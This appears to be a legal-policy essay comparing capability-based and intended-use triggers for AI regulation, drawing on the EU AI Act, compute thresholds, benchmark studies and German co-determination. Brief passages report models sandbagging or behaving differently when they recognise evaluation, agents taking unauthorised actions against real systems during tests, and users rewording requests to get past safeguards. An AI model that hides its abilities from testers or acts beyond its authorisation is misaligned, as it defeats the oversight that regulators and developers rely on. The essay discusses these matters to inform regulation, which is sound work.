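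In one set of results, a model with only 14 billion parameters scored 4.13, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.73. DeepSeek made the smaller model by distilling R1, its much stronger model, into an existing Qwen model. Much of the computation behind the smaller model's ability went into R1, so a count of the smaller model's own training compute leaves it out.

Burden and colleagues describe a threshold of 4.0 as one that GPT-4o would pass, but their table lists its score as 3.90. A regulator that adopted 4.0 based on that description would exclude one of the world's best-known general-purpose models.

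### When tests give the wrong answer

A poorly configured test can understate a model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 builds on V3 and reasons at length before it answers. In the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, V3 scored 1.83, but R1 scored −2.66, third from the bottom, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. If a legal trigger had relied on these scores, a setting in the test software would have let the stronger model escape oversight duties.

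Errors can also overstate a model's ability. The same table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest mathematics, slightly above o1-preview, which is very unlikely to be correct. The researchers filled some gaps in their data statistically, and they present the work as a demonstration with known faults.

The ranking mostly survived changes to the data, even without one of the four tests. But a legal threshold needs more than a stable ranking, because small differences in score matter a great deal to providers near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, 0.05 below GPT-4o. On the published weights, about three more correct answers out of the 198 in GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck, but some models will always be this close.

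If test scores triggered oversight duties, providers would have a reason to score low. A company could train its model to fail the relevant questions, or test it with poor instructions. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the fear of looking incompetent to discourage this, since companies advertise with the same scores. They would also forbid training on the test questions, allow the regulator to use hidden ones, and let the regulator's result prevail if it were higher and obtained by the same method. Reputation is the weakest of these safeguards, because a provider could publish one set of results for customers and submit another to the authorities unless the law required the two to match.

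A model can also behave differently under test without any instruction from its provider. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. If such a model held back, its score would understate its ability, and its provider might not know. Public benchmarks are particularly vulnerable because standard examination questions are easy to recognise. A high score is still good evidence of ability, since a model can rarely solve hard problems by accident, but a low score is weaker evidence of inability.

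Capability tests also become outdated. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended reviewing the tests and thresholds every six months, and suspected that HumanEval was already too easy by May 2025. They also proposed adding SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said that this test was no longer useful, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A legislature that named tests in a statute would have to amend it constantly, so it would do better to leave the choice of tests to an agency, as Article 51 does.

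*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses both computation and tests for dangerous abilities. Computation sets a minimum tier that test results cannot lower, and the tests mainly decide which models belong in the top tiers. This protects against a model that hides its abilities, but only if the model is large. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, because a model trained on unusual data might be hazardous in one field even if it scores poorly in general.

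### General-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments regulate models by capability. In a survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. They read the original laws, guidance and strategies up to 30 July 2026 and recorded individual provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. They also recorded where they found no provision, so a gap in the data means that the jurisdiction has no such rule.

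Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these four areas. Eleven cover all four on paper, and five of those have more than one provision in each. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Duties fall instead on the companies that use or supply finished applications, often under laws written for other technologies.

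The survey includes only places that host no developer of the most advanced models, defined by SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. France and Canada are included because outside estimates put Mistral AI's and Cohere's models below that threshold. The surveyed governments' focus on uses is unsurprising, since nobody trains the most advanced models on their territory. The EU also hosts no such developer, but it can regulate models anyway because few developers can afford to give up its market.

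Counting provisions gives a sentence in a national strategy the same weight as an article of the AI Act that carries fines. The paper is also a draft, and the records of individual provisions are available only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check a doubtful classification. The finding that binding duties on developers are nearly absent is more reliable than the exact percentages, because one counterexample would refute it and the researchers looked for one in each jurisdiction.

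### The dispute over systemic risk

Critics say that the EU's second track abandons the principle behind the rest of the Act. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend on where someone uses a system. The same language model poses different risks when it drafts poems than when it controls a power station. Carey objects that the Act nevertheless sorts general-purpose models into only two groups, with and without systemic risk, while it sorts systems into several levels. He adds that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations could be dangerous in critical infrastructure, while one trained with more might do no harm.

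One argument for capability thresholds is that some dangers exist in a model before anyone chooses a use for it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts a system that evaluates job candidates, which is high-risk because of its task, with the underlying model, which may learn during training to deceive people or get around safety measures. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that a model's ability to produce images of child sexual abuse depends on its training data and safety training, and that every product built on the model inherits this ability or its absence.

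In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The testers only meant to find out what the models could do, so a trigger that depended on a provider declaring a risky purpose would have applied too late.

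This answers the objection to regulating models as such, but it does not justify the 10^25 threshold, and it exposes a weakness in the definition of high-impact capabilities. Because that definition refers to the most advanced models, a model that can help someone make a pathogen could fall outside it once rivals overtake the model, even though it is no safer than before. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this consequence, since their six-monthly updates would remove older models as the threshold rose. A trigger based on danger would need at least some fixed levels of ability, such as being able to give a biology student useful help with a weapon.

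Carey's more persuasive criticism is that the duties for systemic risk stay with the model's provider after the model becomes part of a product, and few duties apply to a system built on the model unless its intended purpose makes it high-risk. He also notes that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models moved risks to fundamental rights from the list providers must examine to one they may consider. The meeting assistant might run on one of the most closely tested models in the world. The model's provider would have checked whether it could help build weapons or attack computer networks, but might never have examined what happens when a manager uses it to rate staff.

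## The arguments for each trigger, premise by premise

Two people can agree on every fact about the meeting assistant and still disagree about whether the employer owes a duty on the day it arrives, because one starts from what the assistant could do to the staff and the other from what anyone plans to do with it. Each position rests on four premises, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

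### The case for capability triggers

The argument for a capability trigger has these premises:

1. The party that would bear the duty also chooses the declared purpose.
2. Purposes change cheaply, while the ability remains.
3. Some harm arises from the ability itself, before anyone uses it.
4. Outsiders can check an ability better than an intention.

If all four premises are true, a law that applies only when a system has a sensitive intended use will often miss the harm or take effect after it has happened, so the duty should begin when the system has the capability.

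Companies do adjust their declared purposes to the rules. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports interviews with companies and civil society organisations about the AI Act. Some interviewees described firms that try to make their products look less exposed to regulation by stressing distinctions the Act does not recognise, and that put off classifying the products until the rules are clearer. One civil society organisation complained that the edge of the high-risk category was so vague it sounded like "a loophole to opt out".

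Authorities read the purpose from documents and need not take the company's word for it, but how well this works depends on whether the sensitive use helps to sell the product. A company can hardly sell software for ranking job applicants without telling recruiters what it does. But the provider of the meeting assistant loses few sales by never mentioning that the product can rate people, so its documents can be honest and consistent and still omit that use.

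Providers choose what their products can do, so they can avoid technical triggers too. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) give an example from farming in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and got crops with similar commercial traits that the rules didn't cover. These crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier.

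That rule, though, listed a technique rather than what the crops could do. A provider can avoid a trigger that depends on the ability itself only by removing the ability. The staff are better off if the meeting assistant's provider blocks ratings to escape a duty, but not if it just deletes a sentence from its brochure. The premise about control therefore still holds, as long as the law measures the ability and not a proxy for it.

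The claim that purposes are easy to change is also true, since a ten-minute management meeting is enough to change one. The law can treat the change as a new trigger, as the AI Act does when an employer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. This works well if the change leaves a trace and little damage occurs before anyone notices, but it works poorly for employee records, because the employer already has them by then.

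Abilities are less stable than the premise suggests. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly. Unlike a machine tool, a cloud assistant can gain or lose an ability overnight. Still, an authority with a small staff would find it much easier to follow these updates than changes in customers' purposes. One provider's update reaches 10,000 customers at once and can appear in a public change log, while each of those customers can change their purpose without telling anyone.

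The premise that an ability can do harm before anyone uses it fits surveillance best, because people feel pressure as soon as they know they could be watched. It doesn't fit medical diagnosis, because software that can find a torn ligament has no effect on a patient whose scans it hasn't been given. A legislature that applies the premise to all AI because it holds for cameras is therefore generalising from an unusual case.

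A model that could help someone make a weapon, such as a pathogen, causes harm only when someone uses it that way. The argument for acting early is that waiting for the first such use would be reckless. Wang and colleagues generally want rules to target uses and consequences, but they accept technical triggers for such cases under three conditions: rules about uses must be demonstrably unable to deal with the risk; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the technical rule must outweigh the damage it does.

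Their examples include filters that stop image generators from making intimate pictures of real people, and bans on face recognition. They cite Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who argue that the mere existence of face recognition is dangerous enough to justify a ban.

Even for weapons, a model's ability is only one link in what Wang and colleagues call a risk chain. Someone who obtains a design for a pathogen still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders and laboratories to hold licences. These barriers still work when a model can design a pathogen, but they protect less well if it finds a route that uses ordinary materials. Attack software faces far fewer physical barriers because the model's output is already close to the weapon. The case for a capability trigger is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than the usual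 comparison with pathogens suggests, although the worst pathogen would do more damage.

Some abilities are easier for outsiders to check than others. An inspector can find out in an hour whether the meeting assistant stores names next to statements. Finding out how much a model could help a chemist takes research, which faces all the test problems that come with capability thresholds. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measurements of AI lose their value once developers optimise for them. The usual response is to replace the test with a better one, which will lose its value in the same way. The article recommends oversight systems that can detect when their own instruments are failing.

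For open-ended abilities, intention can be easier to establish than capability. If a hospital has written an AI model into its procedure for reading scans and trained 30 doctors to use it, the hospital's intention is clear, but whether the model reads scans well is much harder to determine. The premise about checking holds for definite functions such as recording, storing and identifying, but not for AI abilities in general.

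### The case for intended-use triggers

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Harm depends mostly on the context in which someone uses a system.
2. A general-purpose system can do so much that ability no longer separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.
3. Duties cost money and cause delay.
4. Tests and safeguards need a defined use.

From these it follows that the law should save its duties for systems that someone means to use in a sensitive way.

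The legal scholar Martin Ebers bases his idea of "truly risk-based" regulation on the premise about context. He wants the law to regulate applications rather than the technology, weigh benefits against risks, rely on evidence and correct its categories when they prove wrong. He considers the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk inconsistent with this approach. *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, applies similar reasoning to computation, arguing that a small system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a huge model that never leaves the laboratory.

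But Ebers is almost as critical of the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list fixes typical cases in advance, without anyone assessing the risk of the particular system. It can cover a tool that finds duplicate records, unless the provider documents that an exception applies. A health application that affects patients, however, may escape the high-risk rules because it doesn't count as a medical device. So a system's declared purpose is only a rough proxy for its context.

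Providers often don't know the context in which their systems will be used. A representative of the forklift maker Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a provider can't give customers all the information they need without knowing what they will use the system for. The premise that harm depends on context supports a trigger based on what the deployer does much more than one based on what the provider wrote before the sale.

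It also leaves open who should prevent the harm, even when the user's purpose is what makes the conduct harmful. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a law that deals only with uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer of the underlying model might have no duty to make fraud harder. Ball supports enforcing existing law against fraudsters and sees some role for rules about uses in advance, but he argues that these aren't enough because one developer can sometimes stop more harm than thousands of investigations.

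Another limit is that Ebers himself doubts a risk-based approach suits fundamental rights at all, because it averages harm across society and treats violations as matters of degree. An employer that secretly scores one employee has violated that person's rights, even if the average employee faces little danger. German co-determination protects such a right, so a low probability of harm is a weaker objection to co-determination than to a product safety rule.

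An ability trigger helps an authority find harmful systems only if some systems have the ability and others don't. In the earlier example of 1,000 workplace systems, 400 had a listed ability and 48 of those did harm, which is 12%, compared with 5% of all 1,000. If general assistants replaced most of the older software, 980 systems might have the ability, including all 50 harmful ones. The harmful share among them would then be 5.1%. The trigger would still cover every harmful system, but an authority could do nearly as well by picking systems at random.

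Wang and colleagues argue that when legislators regulate such systems as one group, the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use raises its own concerns, such as unsuitable content, invented facts or security holes. These uses have only the model's technical properties in common, so legislators base their rules on those.

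The best reply is to define the ability more narrowly, as what the system can do as installed. Systems that run the same model can differ greatly, since one employer may have connected it to personnel files or to a log that managers can read, while another has not. The Hamburg Labour Court made a similar distinction when it considered whether the employer, rather than the provider, could see what staff typed into ChatGPT. The reply also works for rare abilities, since very few models can do the things that worry governments most. For common abilities such as summarising, ranking and drafting, the objection to capability triggers still holds unless the law adds a condition about access or data.

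The last premise is that an oversight duty is easier to carry out when a system has a defined task. Wang and colleagues compare generative models with predictive systems, which developers train for one task, such as forecasting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Evaluators can test a predictive system against known results, and they know what to measure, which inputs to expect and how another evaluator could repeat the test. They have none of this for a model without a defined task, and its scores on general tests are weak evidence of how it will perform in a particular office.

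What counts as accurate depends on what a system is used for. Hacker and colleagues criticise the AI Act for requiring an appropriate level of accuracy from every high-risk system. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, software that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. A hospital would want to know how many sick patients the software finds and how many healthy ones it wrongly flags, and the right balance depends on the disease.

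The premise is convincing for duties to test performance or bias. It is much less relevant to duties to inform staff, keep a log, protect a model against theft or report an accident, because a company can do these without knowing every use. Some safeguards for general models can also be tested against a specific target. For example, a tester can ask an image generator for forbidden pictures 1,000 times and count how many it produces, whatever customers normally use it for.

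### Compliance costs and legal uncertainty

Few people deny that oversight duties cost money, but it is harder to establish whether an intended-use trigger keeps the cost down. The Bertelsmann study offers some of the more detailed evidence on this. It draws on 15 semi-structured interviews held in September and October 2025, most of them video calls of 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. The companies ranged from small firms to multinationals and worked in fields such as banking, health care, manufacturing and law.

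Most interviewees supported the AI Act's aims, and companies generally liked the idea of stricter rules for riskier systems, but they had trouble finding out which rules applied to them. "Are we prohibited, high risk or are we low risk?" asked one regulatory specialist, who said the answer affects a product's budget, development time and sales. Another interviewee described customers who wanted a machine to stop when a camera detected something wrong in the operator's face, but who hesitated because they had no idea whether this was legal in the EU. The Act bans emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for safety, so it may well be legal.

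Several companies complained of doing the same work twice. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed. Jungheinrich's representative spoke of having to write 20 or 50 documents and keep them up to date. A legal technology firm said that every round of development now included an extra legal review. Some companies limited or avoided high-risk systems, even when this meant losing business.

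The burden was heaviest for small firms, which have no legal department to handle it. The head of research at Empion, a human resources company, said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that documentation was part of good engineering, but she also called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. Civil society organisations rejected the idea that the Act threatens competitiveness. One of their representatives asked what kind of innovation people wanted to protect and for whom, and accused large technology companies of causing delays and then using them to demand more time.

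These interviews show what problems companies expect, but not how common or expensive they are. The researchers chose participants for their variety, not at random. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and helped find contacts. Much of the testimony was prediction because the duties for high-risk systems had not begun. The study gives no figures in euros. The interviews also took place before the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems and before the EU postponed the rules, which should have relieved some of the worry about deadlines and missing examples. Hacker and colleagues note that their policy proposals go beyond what the interviewees said.

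A bigger problem with using this evidence to support intended-use triggers is that most of the complaints are about the high-risk rules, which already depend largely on intended purpose. Companies were describing the cost and uncertainty of an intended-use trigger. Their testimony supports lighter duties, better guidance and less duplication. It can't show that a capability trigger would have cost more, because nobody asked them to compare the two. A threshold of 10^25 computing operations is crude, but a company that has never trained a large model doesn't need a lawyer to know it is below the threshold.

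Ball makes the related point that rules about uses can spread paperwork through the whole economy. Every bank, clinic and employer that adopts AI may have to write an assessment before the AI has harmed anyone, on top of its existing legal duties. A threshold for the most advanced models affects only a handful of developers at first. Ball doesn't favour such thresholds either, because a fixed threshold covers smaller firms as the technology advances. But his argument reverses the usual assumption about compliance costs. A capability trigger burdens many organisations if the ability is common, like making a searchable record of staff, and fairly few if it is rare.

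A legislature could also do without a special trigger for some duties. Hacker and colleagues argue that ordinary liability law already requires anyone who uses a potentially harmful product to take reasonable precautions, including monitoring it. This requirement covers every AI system, high-risk or not, and courts adjust the standard to the circumstances. They therefore suggest deleting the AI Act's duty on deployers to monitor high-risk systems where it only repeats this requirement. This would reduce paperwork, but liability law depends on victims knowing about the harm and being able to afford to sue. An employee whose manager secretly consulted a rating is unlikely to know about the harm or be able to afford a lawsuit.

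### When the legal stand-in fails

Both triggers usually rely on proxies, which are facts that are easier to establish than what the legislature cares about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how such proxies stop serving their purpose. On its account, an imperfect proxy can still be a reasonable choice. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour prohibits some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than a rule to drive safely. A proxy becomes a problem when it no longer fits the law's purpose and the law isn't updated.

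American export controls on supercomputers are a good example. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so officials kept raising the limit:

| Year | Limit (millions of theoretical operations per second) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
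| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The last limit was about 436 times the first. By the late 1990s engineers could also link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government kept the measure until 2006.

According to the article, the same will happen to thresholds for training computation. More harmless models cross the threshold as computing power gets cheaper, and models below it become more capable as training methods improve. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. A single adjustment can't correct both errors, because raising the threshold exempts dangerous models along with harmless ones.

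Wording that describes a technology's purpose well enough can also fail if legislators have the wrong object in mind. In 1998 the US Congress prohibited the distribution of technology primarily designed to decrypt copyrighted works. It was targeting "black boxes", physical devices with almost no legitimate use, but these never became common, and pirates shared free software instead. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links to websites that offered it, which brought the law into conflict with free speech.

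Another American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. Read literally, it covers anyone who breaks a website's terms of service, and prosecutors brought such cases before the courts narrowed it. Website owners could therefore decide what counted as a crime by how they wrote their terms. The AI Act has a milder version of this problem. If a chatbot's terms exclude hiring, an employer that uses it to rank applicants can take on the provider's duties, even if nobody at the company has read the terms.

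*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still works, and giving agencies the power to update it fast. Drafting errors can also require quick correction. In 2011 Nevada defined self-driving cars so broadly that the term covered ordinary new models with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law. The paper's advice is useful for either trigger, but it suits numerical thresholds better than declared purposes, because an agency can raise a threshold in a day but can't so easily correct a purpose that each provider writes for itself.

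### Which premises hold for which harms

Two of the eight premises hold in almost every case. The party that would bear a duty nearly always has some control over the purpose it declares, and every duty imposes some burden. Whether the other six hold depends on the harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it as precisely as they can. Following this advice leads to different choices of trigger in different parts of AI law.

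The premises behind a capability trigger are strongest for monitoring at work. The possibility of being watched is itself a burden, an employer can easily change its mind, and an inspector can see what the equipment records. People can also negotiate about monitoring without testing how well the system performs. The main weakness is that so many systems can now monitor workers.

Whether a model ranks job applicants unfairly depends mostly on context, and nobody can measure it without knowing the job, the applicants and how recruiters use the scores. An intended-use trigger therefore suits the duty to test for bias. It also suits medical diagnosis. Its weakness is that the provider controls how the intended use is described, which matters less for a specialised hiring tool than for a chatbot.

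When a model can help with weapons or large cyberattacks, context still determines whether anyone gets hurt, but it would be irresponsible to wait and find out. Malicious users don't declare their purpose, so an early trigger has to be based on the model or its developer. These abilities are also the hardest for testers to measure, which is why legislators accept a measure as rough as a count of computing operations.

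For any of these harms, the cost of the duty can change which trigger is better. In the example of 1,000 systems, the capability trigger adds about 19 duties for each extra harmful use it reaches. Suppose a harmful use costs its victim €30,000 and the duty prevents half of such harm. The expected benefit of reaching one more harmful use is then €15,000, so the broader trigger is worthwhile only if each duty costs less than about €790. That would justify a €500 consultation but not a €50,000 licence. If the harm would cost €10 million, the limit rises to about €265,000, which would justify the licence too.

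People who think a trigger is too broad may therefore do better to argue for a cheaper duty than for a narrower trigger. At €500 per consultation, the capability trigger in the example costs €200,000 for its 400 systems. The intended-use trigger covers only 60 systems, so switching to it would cut the cost to €30,000, but the duty would then reach 30 harmful uses instead of 48. Cutting the cost of each consultation to €75 would save the same amount and still reach all 48. Each cheaper consultation would probably prevent less harm, but this option would still prevent more harm overall than switching triggers if consultations kept more than 62.5% of their effect (30/48).

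## Combined triggers tested on hard cases

A legislature can attach different duties to different triggers. For example, it can require a cheap consultation wherever a system has a certain ability, and reserve the expensive duties for organisations that use that ability. This is one of four ways to combine capability and use triggers. The four differ mainly in who has to prove what.

### Four designs

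In a two-step design, capability triggers a light duty and use triggers a heavier one. An employer that installs a system able to record what named employees say would have to tell them what it stores, for how long and who can read it. If managers then used the records to judge staff, the employer would also owe an impact assessment and trained human oversight. To enforce the light duty, a works council or an authority needs to prove only the ability, which the manual or a short test will usually show. To enforce the heavier one, it has to prove use, and the employer holds that evidence. The light duty should therefore include keeping a log of what people ask the system to do. (In Germany, the works council would have a say over the log too, because it records what managers do.)

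In the earlier example of 1,000 workplace systems, a €500 notice for each of the 400 systems with a listed ability would cost €200,000. Suppose the logs show that employers put 80 of them to sensitive uses, including 45 of the 50 harmful ones. A €50,000 duty for each of those 80 would cost €4 million, bringing the total for the two-step design to €4.2 million. Imposing the heavy duty on all 400 would cost €20 million. Imposing it only on the 60 systems with a declared sensitive purpose would cost €3 million but cover only 30 harmful uses. The two-step design would therefore cover 15 more harmful uses at an extra €80,000 each, which is worth paying only if the harm is serious.

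German employees will soon have something close to a combined trigger. Works councils already negotiate over equipment that is able to monitor employees, and the AI Act will add purpose-based duties for deployers of high-risk systems. The two laws can coexist because Article 2(11) of the Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

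A presumption design shifts the burden of proof. Once an authority has proved that a system is capable of a sensitive use, the law presumes that use until the deployer shows otherwise. Under the presumption that DLA Piper sees in the Commission's draft guidelines, the provider relies on its own documents to rebut it. A deployer can offer better evidence, such as access rights, usage logs or an agreement with the works council. Because it is hard to prove that something never happened, the law would have to specify what evidence is enough, for instance a technical lock and six months of logs.

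A third option is to follow export control and combine a list of capabilities with an end-use rule. An agency might list face recognition and the scoring of named people. Providers would check their products against the list, and anyone supplying or using a listed system would owe the duty without further proof. For unlisted systems, the duty would begin when the deployer knew of a sensitive use or an authority informed it of one. The authority would have to prove that the deployer knew, unless the law also treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as American export rules do. General-purpose AI makes the list hard to write, because including "ranking people" would cover every chatbot.

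A functional trigger depends on what a system does inside an organisation, whatever the organisation calls it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe it as an option for AI that a company builds and uses only internally. Duties would apply if the system did consequential work that the company relied on, had access to sensitive infrastructure or ran with reduced safeguards. The trigger combines actual use with capability, since reliance concerns how the system is used, while access and safeguards affect what the installed system can do. The company would report these facts itself, and Kwon and Casper concede that regulators could not easily verify them.

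They also mention a limit on the total computation a system performs while in use, which is easier to verify but may not reflect risk. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 100 billion tokens a day, it would reach a limit of 10^23 operations in five days, even if it only translated old manuals. The same model rewriting the company's training software at 1 billion tokens a day would take 500 days to reach the limit.

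### Whether switching a function off removes the capability

Employers often answer concerns about monitoring by saying that they have switched the function off. This can mean four quite different things. For the meeting assistant's ability to rate speakers, they are:

| Measure | Who can reverse it | Whether staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion: the assistant no longer stores speakers' names | The provider, with a new version | Probably, if they can read the transcripts |
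| Technical lock: the software refuses requests for ratings | The provider, for every customer at once | Only if the provider announces it |
| Permission setting: the employer's administrator has disabled ratings | The administrator, in seconds | Only if the system reports the change |
| Promise: a company policy forbids ratings | Any manager who ignores it | Hardly ever |

Deleting the ability to rate people is the strongest measure, but a provider can't cut it out of a language model, because the model uses much the same skills to summarise an argument as to judge it. The provider can more easily delete the data that make a rating useful. If the meeting transcript contains no names, a manager gets scores for anonymous speakers, although in a meeting of four it may be obvious who said what.

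A technical lock stops the assistant from rating people, but a manager who can export the transcript can paste it into another chatbot without one. An employer that relies on a lock should therefore restrict exports too. Users may also get around a lock by rewording the request.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI contains a phrase that could help to draw the line. Its ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent covers inadequately safeguarded systems that can foreseeably produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". The safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. If this standard were applied to monitoring, a good lock or deletion would count in an employer's favor, but a promise or an ordinary permission setting would not, since reversing either takes no technical work.

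For workplace duties, a better test would be whether the party that owes the duty can restore the ability alone and unnoticed. A permission setting could then count as removal if the system automatically notified the works council of every change, or if changes required a second password held by the council. A provider's lock would remove the ability for the employer, but the provider could still lift the lock, so the provider should have to announce any change in advance. No German court has adopted this test.

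### Four cases

In the table, "settled" means a statute or a high court expressly addresses the point. "Applied" means the outcome follows from applying existing rules to facts on which no high court has ruled. The last four rows are hypothetical because no legislature has enacted these designs for these cases. The AI Act entries describe the high-risk rules as they will apply from December 2027.

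| Trigger | Meeting assistant | Chatbot that ranks applicants | Model used only by its developer | Spreadsheet of staff data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | German works council has a say from the start (applied) | Works council has a say because of usage logs (applied) | California requires risk summaries from large developers (settled); EU duties likely (applied) | German works council has a say (settled) |
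| Intended use, under the AI Act | No high-risk duties while its purpose is minutes (applied) | High-risk duties for the provider or the employer (applied, partly from draft guidance) | No high-risk duties for AI research (applied) | No duties, because it is not AI (applied) |
| Two-step | Notice at once, oversight when managers request ratings | Simple rules for staff at once, full duties when ranking starts | Registration at once, assessment when it gets sensitive access | One general notice, full duties if it selects staff |
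| Presumption | Employer must show a lock and logs | Every customer must show that it does not rank applicants | Developer must show harmless use from its own records | Nearly every employer must rebut |
| List and end-use rule | Duty if the list includes transcripts with names | Duty once the employer knows of the ranking | Duty if the list includes the model's abilities | Duty only for a known sensitive use |
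| Functional | Duty once managers rely on ratings | Duty once recruiters rely on rankings | Duty once the company relies on it or gives it sensitive access | Duty if it determines pay or dismissals |

The meeting assistant suits the two-step design best. Staff may feel watched as soon as transcription begins, so some duty should begin then too. But an employer that only wants minutes should not have to treat the assistant like recruitment software. A functional trigger would come too late, because nobody relies on a rating until a manager has made one.

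The light duty could draw on German practice. According to CMS, employers and works councils have often agreed that participants must know in advance about recordings of Teams meetings and have an active way to object. CMS thinks similar terms could work for Copilot. It also suggests a trial agreement for a fixed period, during which a group of experts monitors how staff use the AI or the works council has audit rights. The two sides would negotiate permanent terms only after the trial, once they knew which risks had appeared.

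When a manager uses the chatbot to rank applicants, a capability trigger for monitoring protects the manager rather than the applicants. The company's account logs the manager's questions, so the works council can negotiate over how the employer may use that log. The applicants are not employees, and the log is not what harms them. CMS points to a separate co-determination right over guidelines for selecting staff, which can apply when AI helps draft them. But a manager who pastes in 40 CVs one afternoon has probably not drawn up a guideline.

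The AI Act deals with the right harm, but the duties fall on either the provider or the employer, depending on whether the provider has effectively excluded use in hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* says it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a system's stated purpose to how people actually use it, although it welcomes the draft guidelines as a clarification.

A presumption against deployers would work poorly for this chatbot. If it has 10,000 business customers and 500 of them use it to rank applicants, the other 9,500 would have to prove that they don't. At €300 each, that would cost them €2.85 million. An end-use rule is better because a company that uses the chatbot only for emails would have no oversight duties. The rule should also cover an employer that receives 200 applications a week and deliberately avoids asking how its managers sort them.

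### The model that never leaves the company

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system does real work there, often under looser restrictions than a public product. Developers use "helpful-only" versions of their models, built to comply with any request, and may let these versions change experimental code or start training runs. The safeguards on the public product are therefore a poor guide to what the internal version can do.

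An intended-use trigger modelled on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses would miss this case, because the list does not include speeding up AI research. The Act's separate duties for models with systemic risk probably do apply. They cover models that a provider places on the market, which at first seems to exclude an internal model. But Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The consolidated text published by Osborne Clarke defines putting into service to include "own use in the Union", so a developer that used the model only in its California office could argue that it had not put the system into service.

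The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, and AI built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should protect a company that uses a model to develop its next commercial product. That is the more natural reading, but no court has tested it, and a model that helps build its successor is doing operational work and research at the same time.

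California expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. They must also review those assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". New York's law will impose nearly identical duties from January. These duties already depend on a combined trigger of training computation, revenue and use. The trigger's weak point is "extensively", which neither statute defines. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how far the company depends on the results.

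A functional trigger would answer part of that question, but the regulator still has to learn that the system exists. A public product draws complaints, press reports and outside tests, while an internal one may produce no sign. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to show that a system falls under their authority, but can demand that information only after they have shown this. New York will require large developers to register, but not to list their internal systems. California has no such register but protects certain employees who report dangers. A legislature would do well to adopt both registration and employee protections.

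Internal models also change without a release to mark the change. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although the company never considered any single change important enough to report. Quarterly reports can miss this for weeks. A two-step design could help if the heavier duty depended on events that leave a record. A developer would register each internal model above a computation threshold, and would have to reassess it whenever it allowed the model to alter training software, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Administrators grant such permissions at a definite time, and an auditor can look them up.

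### The spreadsheet

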